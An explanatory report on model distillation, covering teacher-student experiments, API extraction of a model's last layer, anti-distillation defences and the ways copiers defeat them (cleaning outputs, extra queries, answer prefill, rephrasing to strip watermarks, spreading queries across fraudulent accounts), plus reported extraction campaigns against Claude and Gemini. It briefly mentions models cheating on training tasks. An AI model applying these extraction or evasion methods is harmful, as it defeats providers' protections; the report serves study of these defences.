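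To test whether a model of this size could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. That version scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, while the distilled model scored 72.6% and 62.1%. Imitation worked better and, once R1 existed, took little computing. DeepSeek used about 142,000 chip-hours to train R1 and an experimental version, R1-Zero, after pre-training, but only 5,000 to make fine-tuning data.

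### When a teacher beats ordinary training

A company with a large budget can train its model on more ordinary text instead of using a teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when each choice is better. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, using logit distillation for the students.

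For ordinary training, the prediction loss follows a regular pattern:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. More weights or more data reduce the loss, with diminishing returns. A student's loss depends on its own size, the number of tokens it trains on, and its teacher's loss, regardless of whether the teacher reached that loss through size or data.

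Distillation uses computing more efficiently than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data or computing, ordinary training does at least as well. A copier meets the first condition because another company has already paid for the teacher. But the copier's advantage shrinks as its own training budget grows, at least in computing efficiency.

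An API customer can't apply the law's numbers directly, because providers normally return text without the full probabilities. The law also describes how well models predict web pages, which is quite different from solving problems. It does show that a better teacher can eventually produce a worse student. A better teacher's predictions are harder for a student with limited capacity to match, and beyond some point this difficulty outweighs the benefit of learning from better predictions.

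### The strongest teacher is often not the best

When students learn from text, the stronger model is also not always the better teacher. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the choice of training examples. In each, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. The student averaged 41.6 with R1 as the teacher for mathematics and 44.2 with QwQ-32B, although R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a test based on an Indian engineering entrance exam. With Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the student averaged only 30.6. The experiments don't isolate the reason.

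Filtering answers for correctness did not improve results on mathematics. Training only on answers that another model judged correct gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random selection of the same size. The choice of questions mattered more. Training on the two best sources of coding questions gave scores about 5 points higher than training on a mixture of sixteen. A copier can therefore keep most of the answers it buys and may need only a few good sources of questions, which supports the lower estimates of what its queries would cost.

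The team then scaled up to 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The resulting student, with 7 billion weights, averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's own student of that size. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, it scored 10.2%, while the model it started from scored 12.7%. Imitation can greatly improve how a model uses its knowledge without adding much to it. Gudibande and colleagues had also found in 2023 that imitation added little knowledge.

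A teacher's value also depends on what the student has already learned. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from the Allen Institute for AI's work on its open models. A 7-billion-weight model, already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, averaged 70.3 on a set of tests. When the team fine-tuned it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2, the student's average fell to 64.5. When they instead paired each of those same answers with a worse one from a tiny Qwen model and trained the student to prefer the better of the two, its average rose to 72.9.

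### Where another model's outputs enter training

Because the Olmo team publishes its data for every stage, outsiders can see where it used other models. The team deliberately included reasoning traces in the last part of pre-training. Even developers who avoid doing this may train on a rival's text by accident. DeepSeek says that the web pages it used to pre-train V3, the base for R1, contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it didn't add them on purpose.

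After pre-training, each stage of making the 32-billion-weight reasoning model used other models for a different purpose. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as limits on length or format.

| Stage | What other models supplied | AIME 2025 | IFBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and R1 | 66.2% | 37.0% | 55.7% |
| Training on pairs | Better and worse answers from two Qwen3 models | 70.7% | 34.4% | 57.6% |
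| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Test cases from GPT-4.1, grades from Qwen3 32B | 72.5% | 47.6% | 58.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | The same | 78.1% | 68.1% | 56.7% |

The model had most of its mathematical ability after fine-tuning on about 2.25 million examples. Precise instruction-following came much later, largely from reinforcement learning, and the GPQA score barely changed at any stage. GPT-4.1 also wrote the tests that the team used to discard faulty programs from the fine-tuning data, and it rewrote unclear questions. Qwen3 32B graded open-ended answers that a program couldn't check. Such help improves a student model even if the student never imitates the helper's text.

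How much each training stage contributes depends heavily on the starting examples. The Olmo team also made a version that answers directly, without a long trace. It scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning, 23.3% after training on pairs, and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. The two versions differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that training on a teacher's long traces can provide much of the improvement that would otherwise have to come from reinforcement learning.

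### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

In DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, the student makes 16 attempts at each question, and a program gives each attempt $i$ a score $r_i$. Training then uses

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores. Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, and those with a negative $A_i$ less so. The calculation also compares how probable each token is under the current student with how probable it was under the slightly earlier version that wrote the attempt.

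An answer bought through an API doesn't fit this calculation because a different model wrote it, the probabilities behind it are hidden, and it may take steps that the student would almost never take. It also lacks the student's characteristic mistakes, so training on it can't make those mistakes less probable. Generating the student's own attempts takes a lot of computing. For Olmo 3's larger model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the 8 machines that updated the weights still spent three-quarters of their time waiting for attempts.

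The method teaches nothing when all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, because every score then equals the average. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the share of questions that teach the student something is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

When a student model's success rate is 0.1%, only 1.6% of questions are useful for reinforcement learning. The share rises to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to 81% at 10%. A rival's worked examples can be valuable because they may raise the student's success rate from almost nothing to a level where reinforcement learning can work.

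R1-Zero shows that a model can sometimes learn to reason without starting examples. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without fine-tuning it first, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, close to R1's 79.8%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the team added a few thousand starting examples, which improved instruction-following but lowered the AIME score to 59.0% until further training restored it.

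The base model already scored 15.6%, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward. Two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, made no meaningful progress on AIME when the team tried the same method on them. The base model may also have learned something about reasoning from the OpenAI text in V3's training data. To check this, the team applied reinforcement learning to a mathematics model that Alibaba had released before OpenAI's o1, and which therefore couldn't have seen traces from reasoning models. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. R1-Zero therefore shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without a set of worked examples, provided that a program can check its answers, but not that a model could do as well without ever having read another model's text.

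### How much computing distillation saves

Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold is based on results like these. For models distilled from R1, the estimated saving depends heavily on the test. On GPQA, they match ordinary models that used several times more pre-training computing, and on MATH, they match models that used roughly hundreds of times more. Savings that vary this much are weak evidence about a model's general ability, so Epoch AI looked for cases that covered many tests.

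Olmo 3, which was trained partly by distillation, came close to Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means about a sixth of the computing. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the effect of distillation, because Olmo 3 had other improvements as well. Olmo 3 also doesn't quite match Qwen 3 32B, trailing it by about ten points on GPQA. But the comparison may understate the effect of distillation if Qwen 3 used it too. Ettinger and colleagues think that at least the smaller Qwen 3 models owe their lead on knowledge tests to learning from Qwen's largest model.

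The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from larger ones. Their speed suggests that they may have several times fewer weights. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. OpenAI has full access to the larger models, so an outsider would probably get worse results.

Epoch AI doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, and simple arithmetic supports the doubt. If distillation can't replace a fraction $f$ of the computing a developer would otherwise need, and cuts the rest $k$-fold, the overall saving is

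$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}$$

If reinforcement learning and the experiments around it make up 30% of a developer's computing, distillation would reduce the total only 3.3-fold even if it replaced all the rest. At 50%, the reduction would be twofold. A tenfold reduction would require distillation to replace at least 90% of the computing.

### A smaller share of the result, but a faster start

Developers have been using a growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning, so the same arithmetic implies that distillation is becoming less important. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, makes this case from experience in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. A typical fine-tuning dataset has around a million prompts with good answers, and the prompts are often harder to get than the answers. A copier that has both still faces a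 long process of generating more data, filtering it and running extensive reinforcement learning.

Lambert also doubts that copiers gain much from using the strongest closed models as graders during reinforcement learning, because the grades are unreliable and the queries too expensive. If a smaller open-weight model is often the better teacher, a developer may not need Claude or GPT.

Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils from other models, reached a similar view in a June 2026 essay. He argues that distilled text gives reinforcement learning a starting point, but the large gains come later. The harder problems are building varied tasks, keeping models from cheating on them, and making the checks reliable, and training on a rival's answers solves none of these problems. He notes that Western developers also buy worked examples from human experts through companies such as Scale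 and Mercor. Chinese developers could hire experts too, but models are cheaper and easier to work with. On this view, cutting off access would raise their costs without stopping their progress.

Both say distillation can still help a model get started. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American developers are far ahead. A follower could collect some prompts, buy answers from a frontier model, and fine-tune its own model on them. If this raised the model's success rate on such problems from 0.1% to 10%, the share of useful questions in reinforcement learning would rise from 1.6% to 81%, and the model would at first learn about fifty times as much per hour of computing. Reinforcement learning might still provide nearly all of the final score, but it would have begun much sooner.

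A company without another model's outputs to learn from could have its own model make a huge number of attempts, fine-tune it on the few that succeed, and repeat. Millidge says this works but wastes computing. The DeepSeek experiments suggest that the waste is serious when the base model is weak. The 32-billion-weight model scored 25.6 points lower on AIME with reinforcement learning alone than with R1's examples, while R1-Zero, which had a much stronger base model, came within 2 points of R1 without starting examples. A rival's outputs should therefore help most in fields where the copier's base model almost always fails, and much less where it already succeeds fairly often.

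### From small students to frontier models

The largest student in these experiments had 70 billion weights, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. The distillation scaling law is based on much smaller models, so its predictions for strong students are extrapolations. Larger students can learn more from a teacher. But a company near the frontier already has a model only months behind the best, so its model has less left to learn than a small Qwen model had to learn from R1. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

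These experiments also mostly test problems with short, checkable answers, while customers now pay frontier developers for work that takes hours and involves many files and tools. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning for software engineering in R1 because checking each attempt took too long. R1 improved on V3 by only 7 points on a standard test of fixing real software, compared with 41 on AIME.

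The decisive experiment would be to train a frontier-sized model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without. Only a few companies could afford this, and they would have little reason to publish the result.

Nearly all the teachers that worked well in these experiments had open weights and showed their full reasoning, which the best closed models usually hide. Lambert thinks fine-tuning data without the original reasoning would be very hard to train on. If he is right, the results for models trained on R1's outputs apply to a closed model only to the extent that outsiders can recover its reasoning traces.

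## What can be recovered through an API, and how far altered outputs prevent it

Someone copying a model might try to recover its weights, and so obtain the original model, or train a model with different weights to behave like it. Nobody has come close to recovering a frontier model's weights from its answers. Behaviour is much harder to protect because customers pay for the answers, and changes that make them less useful to a copier tend to make them less useful to customers too.

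### Recovering the weights

Anyone who can query a small enough model can work out its weights exactly. Logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no predictions, turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into a probability:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The unknowns are the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $\beta$. Each probability the API returns gives one equation for them, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method on Amazon's prediction service and a different method on decision trees hosted by BigML. They trained the target models themselves, then copied them through the public interfaces with 650 to 4,013 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When an API returned only the predicted category, copying took up to 100 times as many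 queries, but the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

Large language models have proved far more resistant. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered only the last layer. This layer multiplies an internal list of $h$ numbers by a matrix $W$ to produce a logit for each token in the vocabulary. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, $h$ is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 32,000 logits depend on only 8,192 numbers. Once someone has the logits for more than $h$ different prompts, each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of prompts at which this starts reveals $h$, and the logits also reveal $W$, up to a transformation that no query can fully determine.

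With OpenAI's approval, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's would cost under $2,000. This was possible because some APIs at the time returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these features, a customer could work out the full set of logits. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make this harder.

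In that LLaMA model, the last layer has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Earlier methods for recovering deeper layers involve changing an input very slightly and measuring the effect, which isn't possible with a prompt because it consists of whole tokens. Those methods also don't work with some standard components of language models, with rounded outputs, or with models of this size.

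Golowich and colleagues proved in 2025 that a learner can efficiently reproduce a language model if the API returns complete probabilities and the model's log-probabilities follow a simple enough pattern across prompts (recounted in Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*). Real models approximately follow such a pattern, but commercial APIs don't return complete probabilities. "Efficiently" means that the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem, which can still be far too much in practice.

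### How many bits each goal needs

A rough count of information shows how different the two goals are. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, or two terabytes. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so a copier would need at least

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 16}{17} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{11}$$

output tokens to pin down arbitrary weights. At $15 to $25 per million, 940 billion tokens would cost $14 million to $24 million, which a serious rival could afford.

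But a token carries 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and real text is much more predictable. At one bit per token, the copier would need 16 trillion tokens, costing $240 million to $400 million. The copier would also need a method for turning that text into weights, and none is known. Different weights can also produce identical outputs, so even unlimited text might not identify the original weights.

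Copying a model's behaviour may take far fewer bits than copying its weights, because the copier starts with a base model that already has most of the necessary knowledge. In one of Nie and colleagues' experiments, a student model acquired nearly all of a teacher's added skill in mathematics from 2,000 worked answers. If each answer had 256 tokens, the most the team allowed in testing, the set contained at most 9 million bits, about a thousandth of the number in the student's weights.

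### When an API shows only the top scores

A provider can also return scores for only the $K$ most probable tokens, and Nie and colleagues worked out exactly how much this hides. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the lowest score shown is $\tau$. The copier doesn't know the other $V-K$ scores, only that none of them exceeds $\tau$. Many sets of teacher probabilities fit what it can see. At one extreme, the hidden tokens have no probability at all. At the other, every hidden token has a score of exactly $\tau$. The distance between these extremes is the width of the set:

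$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the tokens shown, and $(V-K)e^{\tau}$ is the most that the hidden tokens could add to it. $U_K$ is therefore the largest share of the probability that the hidden tokens could hold. It equals 0 when the copier can determine the teacher's probabilities exactly, and approaches 1 when the hidden tokens could hold almost all of the probability.

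In an invented case, the API shows two tokens, with $e^{\text{score}}$ equal to 8 and 1, and hides eight. The width is $8/(9+8)$, or about 0.47. With 100,000 hidden tokens it would be 0.9999, because many small possibilities add up. For a real model with a vocabulary of 151,936, Nie and colleagues measured an average width of 0.91 when the API showed 20 scores and 0.81 when it showed 100. These are worst cases for raw scores. If the API returns actual probabilities, the copier can see how much probability is left for the hidden tokens, which averaged only 0.18 with 20 tokens shown.

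The team then tested how much of a teacher model's skill students could learn through each kind of access. The teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights. Extra training on school mathematics had raised its score on GSM8K, a set of word problems, from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from the same base model, and the team measured what share of that 40.6-point gain each one recovered.

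| What the student learned from | GSM8K score | Share of added skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores on mathematics questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full scores on the same questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 answers written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |

Top-K training had almost no benefit here. A student model trained on ordinary text, without the teacher's outputs, scored 7.4%, which by the same measure is already 8% of the added skill.

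The student trained on generated text was given whole worked solutions, while the students trained on scores were given only the teacher's predictions within the questions. This may explain why text was more effective than full scores, even though scores carry more information about each token. If an API returned scores alongside the teacher's own answers, a copier could use both. The access modes differed less on programming, where top scores recovered 46% of the added skill, full scores 44%, and generated text all of it.

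These students were easier to train to match the teacher than most copies would be, because they shared its design and starting weights. The absolute percentages could be much lower for a rival's model. Even so, restricting scores mainly protects the last layer and the exact probabilities, and a copier can train on the text without either.

### Answers designed to be bad for training

A provider that wants to prevent text-based copying has to alter the text itself. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, designed to keep answers useful to readers but harmful to a student. The provider uses a small model, called a proxy, as a stand-in for the copier's student. At each position, it chooses the next token with probability proportional to

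$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p(\text{token})}{T} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(\text{token})\right)$$

where $p$ is the teacher's own probability, $T$ is the temperature, and $\hat{\Delta}$ estimates how much training on that token would worsen the proxy at a chosen task, such as mathematics. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and at zero the teacher writes normally.

Training the proxy on every possible next token would take far too long, so Savani and colleagues compare the proxy with a copy that they have made slightly worse at the task. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, learning that token would probably make a student worse at the task too, so the token gets a higher $\hat{\Delta}$.

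They tested this with a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight student from a different model family than the proxy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at settings where the teacher still solves at least 70% of GSM8K problems, the student's accuracy falls by about 40% while the teacher's falls by 20%. Simply making the teacher's choices more random works much less well, because it had to cut the teacher's accuracy to 20% before the student did worse than it would have with no distillation at all.

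Altering the outputs would still make the model much less useful to honest users. Suppose the teacher's accuracy falls from 87% to 70%, and a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again with the same chance of success. The user then needs an average of 1.43 queries per correct answer instead of 1.15, or 24% more. Many users can't recognise wrong answers, so retrying wouldn't help them. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

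### How the result depends on the copier

The original test assumed the copier would send each question once and train on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies three things about the copier. The query budget is the total number of API calls the copier can make. The data budget is the number of different prompts it has, which can be the tighter limit because good prompts are expensive. The interface profile covers what the API lets customers send, what the provider does to the output, and what customers get back.

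They repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 questions, changing these assumptions one at a time. With no extra queries, basic cleaning of the collected text made distillation worthwhile again at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings. If the API also let customers write the start of the model's answer, the student gained about 5 more points, and with larger query budgets it recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy at all five settings.

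A stronger defence doesn't necessarily solve this, because it makes honest users retry more often. The provider then has to allow each customer more queries, and a copier can use the same allowance. Libon and colleagues gave the copier only as many queries as an honest user would need to get correct answers. At the stronger settings, the copier recovered almost all of the accuracy its student model had lost.

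Extra queries also add little to a serious copier's costs. Buying four times as many answers would raise the budget of the laboratory described earlier by only about 10%. A defence that only forces copiers to make more queries therefore burdens academics most, as a higher API price would.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the problem as a game. The provider alters its answers as much as it can without departing too far from the original model, and the copier then gives more weight in training to whichever answers teach its student most. The researchers also propose a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, which chooses tokens with probability proportional to

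$$p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma} \times p_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much influence the weaker proxy has. The teacher becomes less likely to choose tokens that it rates far above the proxy, since a student presumably has most to learn from those. On GSM8K the results were:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, all answers weighted equally | Student, useful answers weighted more | Time to generate answers |
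|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling appears to work well against a copier that trains on everything equally. But if the copier chooses what to emphasise, the method lowers the student model's accuracy by only 5 points, while the provider's own model also loses 5 points and takes nearly three times as long to generate its outputs. The extra time would matter less for a frontier model, which is far larger than any proxy model it would need.

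These defenses can also make the reasoning harder for users to follow. In these tests, some defended answers degenerated into a single repeated word. A Claude model graded how easily a reader could check each step, and it gave more high scores to Product-of-Experts than to antidistillation sampling.

### After further training

Both re-evaluations measured the student straight after it had learned from the teacher, but a serious copier would then use reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage lasts through that step, using antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three initially harmed a student with 0.5 billion weights. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as one that had learned from unaltered answers, and better than one that had used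 reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting, which made the teacher nearly useless to anyone, did lasting damage.

This fits the earlier evidence that a teacher's examples matter mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Even flawed examples can apparently serve this purpose, so the defence would have to remove almost everything useful from the answers.

Hiding reasoning traces may protect closed models less than Lambert's doubts about training without the original reasoning suggest. Leading APIs hide the full reasoning but return a summary of it with the answer. In the same study, Javaheri and colleagues trained some students on the full hidden reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and others on approximate reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers. After reinforcement learning, the two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the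 summaries customers use to understand an answer also help a student learn how to reach it. The students had at most 3 billion weights and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for a frontier-sized student doing long software tasks.

### Altering answers only for suspected copiers

Honest customers lose much less if the provider alters answers only for accounts it suspects. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity so that it writes in an awkward style for those accounts. For example, the model may pursue a false start or an irrelevant problem before returning to the question. The method needs little extra computing and mostly keeps the final answers correct. On mathematics tests, it lowered the accuracy of models trained on these answers by roughly 6% to 12%.

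The protection disappeared when a 14-billion-weight open model rewrote the answers in a plain style. A model of that size needs about $2.8 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token, so generating 400 billion tokens takes about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Even at a tenth of the chip speed assumed earlier for training, the rewriting would cost about $215,000 in rented H100s, compared with up to $10 million for the original queries.

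The method also depends on spotting copiers reliably. When half or fewer of the training answers had the altered style, student models did about as well as with no defence, and the harm became pronounced only at 75%. A provider could flag more accounts to reach that level, but then more honest customers would get answers with false starts and digressions. Ngo and Chattopadhyay didn't measure the effect on those customers.

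### Making the copier ask more often

Some defences are meant to increase the number of queries a copier needs by a predictable factor. For APIs that return scores, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add random noise to the scores that suspected accounts receive. A copier can average the noise away by repeating a query, but they prove that it needs at least

$$M \geq \frac{v}{v_{\text{use}}}$$

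repetitions for each input, where $v$ is the amount of noise, measured as a variance, and $v_{\text{use}}$ is the amount the copier can tolerate. Reducing the noise to a tenth takes at least ten queries. If the provider always adds the same noise to the same input, exact repetition doesn't help at all.

A copier doesn't need exact scores for any particular input, because its student model learns from many inputs and the errors can partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues say that nobody has yet proved a minimum number of queries for copying a whole model. Even if copying took ten times as many queries, the extra cost would be the same as that of the tenfold price rise considered earlier, which a well-funded laboratory could probably afford. Honest customers get exact scores unless the provider flags them by mistake, in which case they get worse predictions but keep their accounts.

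*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) targets copiers who spread their queries over many accounts to avoid detection. A model makes random choices as it writes, so similar questions normally get varied answers, which help train the copy, or "student" model. The method uses the same random numbers for similar questions from different accounts. Within one account, the answers stay as varied as before.

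In the simplest case, which leaves out prompts, accounts that share random numbers all receive the same sequence of outputs. With $a$ accounts making $n$ queries each, the upper bound on the gap between a student's performance on its training examples and on new ones normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{an}$, so a hundred accounts would make it ten times smaller than one would. With shared random numbers, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so extra accounts don't improve it. For real prompts, the effect depends on the range of questions the task covers, so a copier with a wide variety of prompts would probably lose much less. Experiments on mathematics and programming, with a teacher of 397 billion weights and students of 7 or 8 billion, confirmed that the method makes students worse.

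Of all these defences, this one affects ordinary customers least, since someone with a single account gets answers of the same quality and variety as without it. A company whose employees each have an account would notice more repetition when they asked similar questions. The copier would have to either send more queries from each account, which makes the copying easier to detect, or take longer, which makes catching up less valuable.

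### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that lets the developer recognise the text later. In one common type, a secret rule marks half of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often. If they make up 55% of the text instead of 50%, no reader would notice, but 10,000 tokens would contain 5,500 favoured ones instead of the expected 5,000. The normal variation is only about 50, so an excess of 500 is too large to be a plausible accident.

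The watermark can also pass to a student model. According to Diao and colleagues, Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text shows detectable traces of the watermark, even if only a small part of its training data carried it. A developer could therefore test a rival's model for signs of copying without having detected the queries used to copy its own. Most watermarks slightly change the model's choice of words, which makes answers a little worse for honest users, but far less so than a 20% loss of accuracy would.

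A watermark doesn't stop a student model from learning, and a copier who expects one can have another model rephrase the text. Javaheri and colleagues point out that such patterns often don't survive rephrasing. This extra step costs about as much as the rewriting described above. If the copier skips it, the developer gains evidence after the fact, but that evidence is useful only to the extent that the developer can act on it against the rival.

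## Reported extraction campaigns, 2024 to 2026

Since early 2025, American developers and the US government have accused eight Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American models without permission. Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, and the companies have said little.

### The first accusations

OpenAI has complained publicly about extraction since early 2025, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In February 2026 it sent a memo to members of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek, the website Dear Hueman reports. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that OpenAI found copiers changed their methods whenever it changed its protections, and that OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem".

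Google also complained that month, according to Lawfare, about a single campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to obtain Gemini's reasoning. Google didn't name a culprit. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Interconnects assumed for Claude, the campaign would have collected 1 to 2.5 billion tokens.

On 23 February, Anthropic said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot sent over 3.4 million on similar subjects, as well as operating a computer and interpreting images, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek sent about 150,000, asking Claude to reason through varied tasks, grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and write replies to politically sensitive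 questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the company was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

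DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few for a training set. The company had used 800,000 examples to fine-tune the small models it distilled from R1. Lambert thinks the Claude samples probably helped to start off an internal model or went into a small experiment. CNAS argues that the text from Claude, even divided among three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning set by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts that set at 6.4 billion tokens. Interconnects estimates that the three companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, so an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's set. But the shares were far from equal. On the same assumptions, MiniMax collected 20 to 51 times as much text as R1's set and Moonshot 5 to 13 times, while DeepSeek collected only a quarter to three-fifths as much.

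### Larger numbers in 2026

In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also accused foreign actors of using such campaigns to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he acknowledged that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

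In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a campaign larger than the three in February combined. The operators allegedly conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so no single account's volume would have looked odd.

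Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and gives much higher counts. Every figure is a minimum.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
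| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

Alibaba's June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. At its July rate, DeepSeek's traffic would have passed its entire February count in just over four hours. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which would cost $23 million to $94 million if they were all billed as output at list price. That is well above the $10 million for queries in the laboratory budget given earlier, though a company using shared subscriptions or stolen credentials would pay less.

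But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning on software engineering and long tasks, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. But Alibaba's staff also used Claude as a research assistant, to help develop reinforcement learning environments and internal infrastructure. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell which company sent which requests.

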